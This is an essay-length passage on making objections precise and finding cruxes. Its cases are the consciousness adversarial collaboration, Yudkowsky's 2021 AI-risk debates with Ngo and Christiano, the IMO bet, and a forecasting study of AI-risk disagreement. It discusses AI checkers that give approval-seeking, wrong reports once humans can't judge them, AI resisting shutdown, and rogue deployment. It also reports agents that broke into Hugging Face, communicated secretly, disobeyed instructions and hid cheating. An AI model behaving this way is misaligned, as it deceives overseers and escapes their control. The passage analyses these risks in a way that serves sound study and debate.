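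Kahneman, who advised the project's leaders, had warned them that opponents don't change their minds. When faced with an inconvenient result, he said, "their IQ leaps 15 points". On stage in 2023, Dehaene joked that he was following Kahneman's advice and said he was happy. The workspace side's later reply, *GNW theoretical framework*, stresses that several analyses confirmed key predictions. In lecture slides from February 2026, Dehaene (2026) still argued that the front of the brain holds a code for what people consciously perceive. Tononi's side granted that the results hadn't confirmed its prediction about synchrony, but thought the likely reason was too few electrodes.

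Both sides had agreed only that certain results would challenge their theories, not that they would abandon them, so neither broke a promise. Ferrante and colleagues point out that a theorist can change the claim about where consciousness happens in the brain and keep the mathematical or computational core, which the experiment couldn't test directly. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* likewise calls all three of the tested predictions quite peripheral. In Zimmer (2025), the psychologist Joel Snyder objects that other theories could have produced the same predictions.

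Dehaene's side can't easily blame the equipment, because the same analysis found the expected double burst at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain, and the front of the brain responded strongly when the pictures appeared. Boly has a better excuse, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where the synchrony should have been, compared with 472 at the front. More recordings could settle that, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test both theories in other primates and in mice.

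The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Zimmer that the most one can hope for from such a project is that "other people may change their minds". For the checking plan, those people include the directors who will decide whether to go ahead. They can commit to an action, which is easier to enforce than a change of belief. Before the trial, they might agree that if accuracy falls by more than five points on the hardest problems, the company will not let the third model check a fourth, even if the proponent still believes in the plan.

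### People who don't think evidence should decide

All of this assumes that both people think evidence should change their beliefs. In *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020) asked Americans whether they agreed with eight statements, including one that some beliefs are too important to give up, however strong the case against them. In the first of three studies, 375 people recruited online averaged about 70 on a scale where 100 meant complete openness to evidence. About 19 percent scored at or below the midpoint.

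Across the three studies (1,692 people in total), people with higher scores were less likely to believe in conspiracies or the paranormal and more likely to accept mainstream science. These are correlations, so they don't show that the attitude causes the beliefs. The questionnaire also doesn't measure how people respond to evidence. Someone can agree that beliefs should always follow evidence and still explain away every result, and Dehaene and Tononi would presumably both have scored well.

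The finding gives the listener a reason to ask "Could anything change your mind?" before asking what would. A critic who says no may be defending a value, and if so, the pair can skip the trial.

### When the warning comes too late

Some objections are hard to test because the critic expects everything to look fine until the disaster. A critic might say, "The checker will pass every trial you can run, and then fail on the work that nobody can mark." This critic should put the chance of a success when B is false at, say, 80 percent rather than 30 percent. A success then raises the critic's confidence in the plan only from 0.20 to 0.21.

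The critic might be right that a good trial result would be weak evidence, though saying so can look like an evasion. The proponent can make progress by asking why the checker would fail at that point and not before. Perhaps the critic thinks training has taught the checker to write reports that people approve of. Those reports would be accurate while people can judge the work, but once they can't, the checker would keep writing reports they approve of and be wrong.

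The company can test that explanation today. There should already be problems on which experts confidently approve the wrong answer, and a checker trained to match their approval should approve it too. The company could collect mistakes that experts corrected only after the checker's training ended and see whether the checker repeats them. It could also have the checker assess predictions about unfinished experiments, then compare its assessments with the results.

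Intermediate observations like these can substitute for the final one only to the extent that the same cause produces both. People who disagree about the distant future often can't find one that bears much on their dispute, and may settle for something like whether AI will win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed the odds of that after their 2021 debate. If the critic's explanation predicts nothing unusual before the disaster, the company will have to judge it as an argument, and can ask whether each step is plausible and whether the same reasoning would condemn plans that turned out well. It can also choose a reversible version of the plan, which is more useful when there will be no warning.

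### "No test, no objection"

A proponent can also use the question to end the conversation. The critic says something is wrong, the proponent asks what would prove it, and when the critic has no answer, the proponent moves on.

This has some merit. If a vague objection were enough to stop a plan, anybody could easily stop any plan, including the critic's preferred alternative. A company that waited until everyone was comfortable would never act, and doing nothing has risks too.

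The proponent of a plan is asking to do something, and other people will bear much of the risk. A drug company has to show regulators that its product is safe enough to sell, and a doubtful regulator doesn't have to explain how the drug might cause harm. The more damage a plan could do, and the harder it would be to undo, the more of the burden of proof the proponent should carry.

The critic can also ask what would make the proponent drop the plan. Under the plan, the company will trust the stronger model once it has passed "enough" checks, so the critic can ask how many checks are enough and what result would count as failing. If the proponent can't answer after months of thinking about the plan, it is as vague as the objection.

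Always demanding a precise objection can also distort what an organisation works on. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or falls in a common blind spot. Dai argues that leaders probably won't release a system while they can see an unsolved problem, but may well release it despite problems they can't see. So solving the legible problems brings the release closer and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Making an illegible problem legible is therefore "almost as good as solving it".

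The idea began as a vague objection. Dai had felt "inexplicably bad" on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, despite having often said that more philosophers should work on it. Dai woke up one morning and realized why. Dai had actually wanted philosophers to work on the problems that nobody else could see.

Readers of the post questioned its main assumption, that leaders stop when they understand a problem. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. The same reader asked for examples of illegible problems and suspected that many had been neglected for good reason. Dai replied five days later with a list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, which includes people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good. Another reader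 asked how legible the demand for legibility was. Dai agreed that this might be the most important illegible problem, since leaders probably don't realise that they shouldn't base decisions only on the problems they can understand.

The reader's point about xAI is strong. If leaders ignore problems they understand, making more problems legible will achieve less than Dai hopes. Dai's argument also doesn't show that any particular vague objection is right, but it describes a real danger for the checking plan. The company could test for planted faults, shared errors and dishonest checkers, and each good result would make it more willing to trust the fifth model. The critic would then have no allies left, and the one objection nobody had managed to state would remain.

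An objection that stays vague shouldn't give the critic a veto, but the company can record it in the critic's own words, with the date and the case that worries the critic most, a meeting where the fourth model's report shows no problems and everyone accepts it. The company can go ahead with the earlier models, as long as it could still turn back, and name a person to reopen the question before that meeting. It can also ask a few experienced people who haven't heard the objection what they think of the plan. If several of them become uneasy at the same point, the company should slow down there. If the critic looks at an actual report at the meeting and finds that people can judge it after all, the company can drop the objection.

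## Yudkowsky's 2021 debates with Ngo and Christiano on AI risk

Real critics find it harder to put an objection into words than the invented critic of the checking plan, who always succeeds in the end. In late 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a long series of online chats in which its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, tried to explain to other researchers why he expected AI to kill everyone. MIRI deliberately left the transcripts raw, so readers can see how an objection changes from one message to the next.

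### What each of them believed

Yudkowsky thought that soon after someone built AI with general abilities like a person's, it would become possible to scale it up until it destroyed the world. At best, a few groups would have the technology to themselves for three months to two years. In that time, one of them would have to use its AI to stop everyone else. He called this a pivotal act. His stock example was a swarm of tiny machines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on, though he said he had something else in mind. He thought the field had made almost no progress on aligning an AI that could perform such an act.

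Richard Ngo had written a report examining AI risk from first principles, which he discusses with Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). He agreed that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI would be very hard, but he doubted that people would have to face the full problem, because at some point AI would be doing most of the work.

Paul Christiano expected AI to change the world gradually. According to MIRI's overview, he argued that systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were essentially the right technology, and that developers would steadily scale them up over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AI with general human abilities, and that the discovery would take the world by surprise.

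Ngo's hope is similar to the checking plan, since both rely on AI to make later AI safe. Yudkowsky's objection resembles "this just moves the hard part somewhere else".

### Ngo restates the objection

The first transcript, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, begins on September 5. Ngo suggested his own pivotal act, which was to build an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that any AI able to do this would already be extremely dangerous. He compared Ngo's proposal to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. The two skills overlap so much that training one also produces the other.

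Yudkowsky thought alignment research and world conquest both involve searching through possible actions for those that lead to a chosen outcome. He called this "consequentialism", a word that usually refers to a theory of ethics. Nate Soares, MIRI's moderator for the chats, later explained the worry by comparing a good plan to a laser aimed at a small, distant target, which has to correct for fog and mirrors along the way. In this analogy, people who try to switch the AI off are another obstacle like the fog, so an AI that is good at staying on course will tend to resist them unless its developers find a way to make an exception. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy.

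Ngo thought people might wrongly expect intelligent AI to seek power because humans do. Humans evolved by surviving and competing with one another, so their intelligence developed alongside a drive for power. Developers who train a network on mathematics or science put much less pressure on it to seek power. GPT-3 could already do some reasoning but showed little sign of pursuing goals. He therefore expected a period in which AI would be better than people at research but still too weak at pursuing long-term goals to take over.

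Ngo repeatedly put Yudkowsky's view into his own words, in the chat and in shared documents, and Yudkowsky corrected him:

| Date | Ngo's restatement | Yudkowsky's correction |
|---|---|---|
| September 5 | AI that is very good at maths, alignment research or taking over the world will need goal-directed reasoning | He was worried about what developers will build first, and was not saying what is possible in principle |
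| September 8 | Our alignment techniques "will not be good enough" | They are not on course to be good enough, but people could still change course |
| September 8 | An AI that solves such hard problems will need a very general and flexible search | Hardly anything is strictly necessary, but the first such AI will probably work in the ways that are easiest to build |
| September 10 | Consequentialism is the core concept that people fail to grasp | It is one concept that some people have had trouble with |
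| September 10 | No training method keeps an AI thinking about its task and hardly at all about manipulating people | The methods that developers find first, in the little time they have, won't do so |

The second correction took three rounds. Ngo changed the wording, but Yudkowsky objected to "will" again. Ngo then asked whether adding "on our current trajectory" would fix it, and Yudkowsky said yes.

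Four of the five corrections replace a claim that something is impossible with a claim that it won't happen by default. These changes made the restatements more faithful but harder to check. A safe AI scientist would refute the claim that nobody can build one, but Yudkowsky could accept that example and still say that most developers, in a hurry, would build the dangerous kind.

Questions about particular tasks did more to make the objection specific. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. It didn't, because Yudkowsky thought an AI might prove theorems beyond human reach by combining a vast memory for shallow patterns with a deep search. He would switch to that research at once if publishing a proof could somehow save the world. Ngo then tried to predict why Yudkowsky considered science more dangerous than mathematics.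 He guessed it was because people would have to judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky accepted this as one factor and added that a scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and often has to plan experiments, which means choosing actions for their effects.

By the end of the first session, Yudkowsky had stated the objection more precisely. He said that if the likely successors of current AI learn to do some task far better than people, they will tend to generalise to taking over the world. How soon this happens would depend on the task, probably later for proving theorems and sooner for anything profitable or able to save the world.

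### Knowledge that needs homework

Yudkowsky could state the idea of consequentialism in a sentence, but his listeners didn't come to understand it as he did. He blamed this partly on the subject. Some children see from 1 + 2 = 2 + 1 that order never matters in addition, while others need to see it with apples and then again with money. He thought people needed similar "homework exercises" to recognise consequentialism, but admitted he hadn't worked out what they should be. He had grasped the general idea himself only after three examples: human intelligence, evolution, and a time-travel story he was writing.

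This is close to tacit knowledge, and Ngo sensibly asked about cases. In one, a cat sees a mouse and catches it. Ngo suggested that the consequentialism happens somewhere between the part of the brain that recognises the mouse and the part that moves the cat's legs. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that each success or failure adjusts many parts of the cat's brain, so the search for ways to catch mice is spread over the brain and its history and can't be found by inspecting one region. Ngo had been looking for a component, but Yudkowsky used "consequentialism" to mean a pattern in what the whole system achieves.

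Unlike Klein's fire lieutenant, though, Yudkowsky had had no feedback on his judgement, and Ngo's next question was about this weakness.

### What does the theory predict?

In the second transcript, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains*, from September 14, Ngo began with Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky had emphasised AI that improves its own design and so grows rapidly more powerful. AI had since advanced a long way without doing this. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had trusted one big abstraction too much and was now doing the same with consequentialism.

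Yudkowsky replied that he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. He said self-improvement would still matter once AI was capable enough, but something else had happened first. Ngo answered that the argument had relied on the unstated premise that nothing else would make it less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said people should learn to state such premises aloud. Ngo's vague objection, "you trust your abstractions too much", had become a claim about a specific missing premise. The same premise is needed to argue from consequentialism to human extinction.

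Ngo then asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted. The theory describes an agent that multiplies how much it wants each possible outcome of an action by how likely the action is to bring it about, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky thought powerful AI would, by default, plan roughly like this.

Yudkowsky answered that the theory predicts things everybody already knows, such as that people want some things more than others, and that they look for another way to make money if a regulation blocks the first. He compared this to evolutionary psychology's prediction that people enjoy sex, which impresses nobody because they already knew it. Ngo wanted a prediction of something people hadn't already known. He said that clever people have often overestimated how well a beautiful theory fits the data they already have, and that making predictions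 in advance is almost the only reliable protection against this mistake.

Yudkowsky had several reasons for resisting. There were only two examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and the results of both were already known. He said he would have loved a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions, but he didn't have one. Without it, he would act like someone lost in a forest, who guesses which way is north and walks with less confidence than someone with a map. He also suspected that people demand such predictions selectively. Ngo had recommended an essay by Christiano on how fast AI would progress, and Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had demanded detailed predictions from the theories in it.

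*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) reproduces public comments in which Yudkowsky and Ngo continued the argument. Yudkowsky compared Ngo's request to asking Newton for a valuable object produced by calculus. He thought it more useful to ask how anyone knew that planets behave as the mathematics describes. Ngo replied that he first needed to settle whether the concept was clear enough to predict anything. When Yudkowsky told him that something followed from consequentialism, Ngo said, he could judge the claim no better than if the financier George Soros had told him that it followed from Soros's theory of markets. Ngo thought a full explanation would be best, but because Yudkowsky found that so hard to give, he had asked for predictions instead, much as one might ask for a bet.

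Ngo makes the stronger argument in this exchange. A listener who can't see the pattern has to decide whether to trust the person who claims to see it, and a record of surprising successes is one of the few things that would help. Yudkowsky is right, though, that a theory can be true without such a record. Ngo also asked about the wrong field, since even a great success in economics would have been little evidence about how training methods shape an AI.

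He got further later that day by asking for the least impressive thing Yudkowsky thought AI couldn't do before the world ended. Yudkowsky eventually said AI couldn't build a system to make two strawberries identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, and put them on a plate. If an AI did this and life went on as usual, he would be wrong.

Another prediction became vaguer. Yudkowsky first said that he expected AI to kill everyone before companies sold self-driving cars. Two months later he called this incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if". The new wording may have expressed his view more faithfully, but the sale of self-driving cars could no longer prove it wrong.

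### How precise the objection became

In November Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, sent Yudkowsky and Ngo a summary to correct. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument" and to the word "plausible", which Shah had applied to Ngo's idea of using limited AI for alignment research. Yudkowsky thought the danger came from how powerful the work was, however the AI did it. Shah then suggested saying instead that an AI that helps with alignment research enough to make a difference is "almost certainly already dangerous". Ngo said that he hadn't meant only "narrow" AI, and that plenty of people would be willing to use narrow AI in ways that could destroy the world.

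The objection had become much more faithful by then, but mostly one side had been working to understand the other. When Ngo asked Yudkowsky to summarize Ngo's position, Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure he could do it "in a non-straw way". Soares later proposed that each restate the other's view on predictions. Yudkowsky expected to find this harder than usual, because "epistemic helplessness" was painful for him to type out. Ngo was willing, but they took a break and moved on.

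The objection also became easier to check, mostly in the later conversation between Shah and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky complained that optimists keep their descriptions abstract so that the same AI can seem powerful when someone asks about its usefulness and weak when someone asks about its safety. He asked what an AI that safely helps with alignment would actually do. Shah suggested that it could label the parts of a neural network in terms people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for situations in which another AI would misbehave. Yudkowsky replied that "AI helping with alignment" could mean three things:

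- an AI brilliant enough to hand over a complete solution, which would be deadly;
- an AI that helps with reading the literature, which would be safe but too weak to matter;
- new ways of looking inside neural networks, which people were going to try anyway and which he didn't expect to be enough.

Shah meant the third. Yudkowsky objected that better tools would give people stronger evidence that an AI was planning to kill them, but no way to stop it.

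They then reached a claim that researchers can begin to test. Suppose developers train an AI to accept correction on tasks where it is too weak to do harm, then use it for something far more powerful. Yudkowsky expected its skill to carry over to the new work, but not its willingness to accept correction. Shah saw no particular reason to expect safety, but no strong reason to expect failure either. This closely resembles the dispute over whether an accurate checker stays accurate on work nobody can verify. Developers can study small steps of this kind in weaker systems, although a good result might not hold for the large step Yudkowsky feared.

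Progress on the third test was poor. Shah had called the claim that narrow AI can't do better alignment research "a major crux", but after discussing concrete examples, he concluded that it wasn't the crux. In the first session, Yudkowsky had told Ngo that removing five reasons for failure doesn't help much if two harder ones remain. Shah later asked Yudkowsky whether refuting the argument he had given Ngo would change his overall view a lot or hardly at all. The question would have been more useful in September, before Ngo had spent three sessions on the argument.

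At the end of the September 14 session, Ngo said that he had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views but hadn't changed his mind much. He expected to shift somewhat toward them after thinking them over, though probably not most of the way. He was also surprised by how much the disagreement seemed to depend on how suddenly AI would become powerful. Christiano had written about that in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Ngo had asked Yudkowsky to answer.

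### Looking for a forecast with Christiano

The debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano began when Yudkowsky typed his reactions to the essay as he read it. Over the following weeks, the two men looked for an event that would be likely if progress was gradual and unlikely if it was abrupt, or the reverse.

Yudkowsky tried naming things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. These included ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years before the end of the world, and somebody spending $10 trillion on training one AI model. Christiano didn't expect many $10 million programmers, and thought people would have to face the danger from AI before anyone spent $10 trillion. He was happy to bet on economic growth. In a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave a 25 percent chance to four consecutive years of growth above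 10 percent before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and Christiano was unsatisfied with a bet he would pay out only then.

They also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make a bold prediction too, but found no clear disagreement that would be resolved in time. They settled for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six very hard problems for school students.

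Christiano posted the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They staked only their reputations. Christiano gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold, under its time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent. Christiano also gave less than a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky offered no figure for that, so it couldn't show whose view was more accurate.

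The terms still contained a gap, because Yudkowsky's figure was for the ability existing "by end of 2025" and the contest takes place in July. On Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he had raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He wanted the more precise wording, about an AI built before the contest, to settle the bet.

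He also wrote down what he would conclude if he lost. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. A silver or bronze medal would not change either estimate. He warned that the result would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in fields where many people compete, because few had invested in automated theorem proving. He called the forecast mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

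### What the gold medal showed

An AI reached silver-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in 2024, and systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold in July 2025. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who said that its model took two four-and-a-half-hour exams without tools or the internet and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Manifold's question was to resolve "yes" if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged the achievement. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that it had resolved "yes" with Christiano's confirmation.

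Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so it doubles the odds that his view is the better one:

odds after the result = odds before × 0.16 / 0.08

If no AI had won gold by 2025, the odds would have moved the other way, but only by a factor of 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1. The change depends on where an observer started:

| Confidence in Yudkowsky's view beforehand | After an AI wins gold | If no AI had won gold |
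|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 30% | 46% | 28% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |

Christiano called this one bit of "epistemic credit", because a bit is the amount of information that doubles the odds. The changes he had promised to make are about that size, since going from 25 to 40 percent doubles the odds and going from 30 to 50 percent multiplies them by about 2.3. Someone who began by thinking both views equally likely would need four or five independent results like this to become 95 percent sure of one of them.

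Even a two-to-one update is probably too large for the broader question of whether AI progress will be abrupt or gradual. One commenter on the post thought a win for Yudkowsky should raise his standing by a factor of about 1.05, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the forecast. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update very much. Suppose there is an even chance that the two forecasts came from the men's views about abrupt and gradual progress, and that otherwise both views imply a probability of about 12 percent. The gold medal then has a probability of 14 percent on the abrupt view and 10 percent on the gradual one, so an observer who gave the abrupt view a 50 percent chance should raise that only to 58 percent after the medal.

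The comments give good reasons for that discount. One person took Yudkowsky's side "for different reasons than him", another put the chance at 30 percent, and a third guessed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16. So people could expect a gold medal without expecting an abrupt takeoff, and those who did made a better forecast than Yudkowsky, who too had thought it more likely than not that AI would fail to win one. The result is evidence that AI was advancing faster than Christiano thought, but weaker evidence that it was advancing more abruptly. A silver medal followed a year later by a gold could easily be fast but gradual progress.

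Yudkowsky might have earned more credit if he had committed to a higher probability. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want to claim more than a factor of two, and suggested that he publish a higher figure in advance, so that Christiano would gain correspondingly more if Yudkowsky was wrong. Yudkowsky did not give one, so Christiano treated "more than 16 percent" as exactly 16. At 30 percent, the gold medal would have counted in Yudkowsky's favor by nearly four to one.

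After the result came in, another commenter admitted to having lost track of the original disagreement. The forecast was far easier to check than anything Yudkowsky and Ngo had produced, but it had moved far from the question of whether AI will kill people. Yudkowsky had also made some concessions without any bet. In a later chat, Ngo asked him whether GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view, and Yudkowsky granted that it was some evidence for a view that seemed close to Christiano's.

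### How the format helped and hindered

Debating in writing helped with accuracy. Ngo and Yudkowsky could return to a sentence days later and argue over the word "will", which few people would do aloud, and Soares could spend several pages on the laser analogy between sessions, when nobody was waiting for a reply. Soares also helped by asking for a restatement when he suspected a misunderstanding and by saying so when the two were going in circles.

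Yudkowsky later noticed that he had come to the debate with things he wanted to say while Ngo had come with questions, which made Yudkowsky seem to be evading them. He thought they should both have stated their positions first. Ngo spent so much of the debate probing Yudkowsky's views that his own remained sketchy, and on September 25 Ngo shared a document explaining more of what he believed.

The chats also kept drifting into abstraction. On September 14 Yudkowsky and Ngo both wanted to discuss specific ideas, yet they spent most of an hour on what makes a theory trustworthy. Yudkowsky wanted somebody to shut down every digression, and later admitted he was surprised by how badly he himself had stuck to concrete details. Ngo thought some of the abstractions were too important to the argument to leave out. He suspected that the format was reaching diminishing returns and suggested writing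 longer essays instead. The sessions ran for hours, sometimes until nearly midnight for Ngo, who twice mentioned being tired or sleepy.

The audience made both men more careful and less open. Soares could point out where readers would probably object, and Yudkowsky could correct the record before summaries spread. He asked readers not to report any of his replies as his "main idea", because what he stressed depended on where the other person was stuck. He also recalled that in 2008 he had concentrated on rebutting Hanson because the audience was agreeing with Hanson, when he should have asked how reality might differ from both their views.

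Because the chats were public, Yudkowsky would not name his preferred pivotal act or describe how somebody might build more powerful AI, and he would say only that his probability of a "miracle" saving the world was below 10 percent. Ngo avoided international politics, partly because the subject was sensitive to discuss in public. Yet Yudkowsky's objection depended on the claim that no safe act was powerful enough to save the world, and Ngo's answer depended partly on what governments might do. Soares offered to cut sensitive passages before publication, but Yudkowsky was reluctant to have discussions they planned to delete, because the rest of the debate would make less sense without them.

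## Crux-finding between people who disagree about the danger from AI

Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano chose their own questions, and nobody scored their cruxes. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, organised a more systematic search, paying 22 people to spend eight weeks looking for questions whose answers would change their minds about AI catastrophe.

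### Forecasters and worriers

The institute had run a tournament in 2022 in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an exceptional record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. Months of discussion hardly changed these estimates. Some readers, including the blogger Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before.

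*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew a lot about AI. Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

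The sceptics began by reading a series of essays by Karnofsky. Both groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
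| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six gave political reasons. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than these three had expected.

### How the study scored a crux

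The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions whose answers would be known by 2030. Participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of them and about an hour on each of another four. For each question, they estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe after a "yes". The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe after a "no", using the same rule of probability that the checking plan's proponent and critic used for B.

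One score, the "value of information", measures how much a person's forecast would change, on average, if they learned the answer to a question. Suppose someone thinks catastrophe has a 25 percent chance and the answer to a question has a 20 percent chance of being "yes". A "yes" would lower their forecast to 6.2 percent, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues rate such a question as roughly 5 to 10 percent as informative as an oracle who could say whether AI will cause the catastrophe. At least half the people in each group had a crux that informative. Because the score is an average, a question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen scores very low.

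Another score, the "value of discrimination", measures how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people. One of the best questions by this measure was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A "yes" would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations more than theories, while a "no" would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap for the median pair by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

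Large reductions in the expected gap are hard because, if a person's forecasts are consistent, their possible future forecasts, weighted by likelihood, must average out to the present one. So if two people think a "yes" is equally likely, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer together. For that, they have to disagree about the crux question as well as about catastrophe. The invented trial of the checker does better because the proponent gives success a 78 percent chance and the critic gives it 42 percent. If the true chance is midway between, at 60 percent, the expected gap falls by a quarter, from 50 points to about 37.

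The sceptics' low forecasts also limit how far they can expect to raise them. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it above 1 percent, because that possibility alone would bring the average of their possible later forecasts above 0.1 percent.

The best cruxes for the concerned group were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways. Research that settled one group's doubts would often not settle the other's. Near-term economic effects and many advances in AI's abilities, though often debated, were weak cruxes for both groups. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is mainly because a change of mind among trusted peers would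 suggest that surprising new evidence had appeared.

### Why the gap stayed open

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the disagreement. In a survey at the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and their lists for the other side largely matched what that side had written. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, and the sceptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was unsolved. The task was easier than an ideological Turing test, because nobody had to pass as a believer in the other side's view. Some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them, and a person can list an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

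Timing explains more of the disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The groups were also close when asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and a collapse in well-being. The concerned group put the chance at 40 percent and the sceptics put it at 30 percent.

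The two groups also started from different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while one concerned participant thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Facts that emerge by 2030 are unlikely to settle which framing is right.

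Rosenberg and colleagues also allow for simpler explanations. Perhaps nobody thought of the best questions, or perhaps events before 2030 will reveal little about 2100. They didn't ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together, so the combined effect could be larger than the 5 percent. The study later appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

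### What has happened since

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025. But the 2023 study had found many such milestones to be weak cruxes, so a sceptic could admit that they forecast this one too late without changing their forecast of catastrophe.

The question about METR has a partial answer. METR studied AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which AI runs without the company's permission, but could not have made it very robust. If a company could easily have stopped the agents, they hadn't clearly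 shown that they could avoid shutdown. The deadline is more than three years away, and AI has improved a good deal since March.

The sceptics had also wanted to see harmful power-seeking in practice, not just in theory. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Christiano, who argued in 2021 that AI progress would be gradual, says in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. The main differences, he says, were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and weren't trying to take over completely. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, accepts that the agents communicated secretly, disobeyed instructions and covered up cheating, but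 finds little evidence that they acted "of their own volition".

Rosenberg and colleagues had anticipated this problem. If a question asks whether an AI will resist shutdown, someone who expects AI to be dangerous may imagine an alarming case, while a sceptic imagines one that only technically counts. The two can give the same odds and still disagree later about whether it happened. To prevent this, they would have to agree beforehand whether, for example, agents that break into a computer to improve their test scores count as seeking power. The sceptics at Breakthrough weren't necessarily in the study, so their reaction doesn't show whether its 11 sceptics have changed their minds. The institute could find out by asking those 11 again.

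### Two camps write down what they share

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and soon becoming far more capable than people. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the same month, argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a workshop on AI that July, Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* side, Sayash Kapoor from the other side and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which the two sides strongly disagreed. They were surprised to find none.

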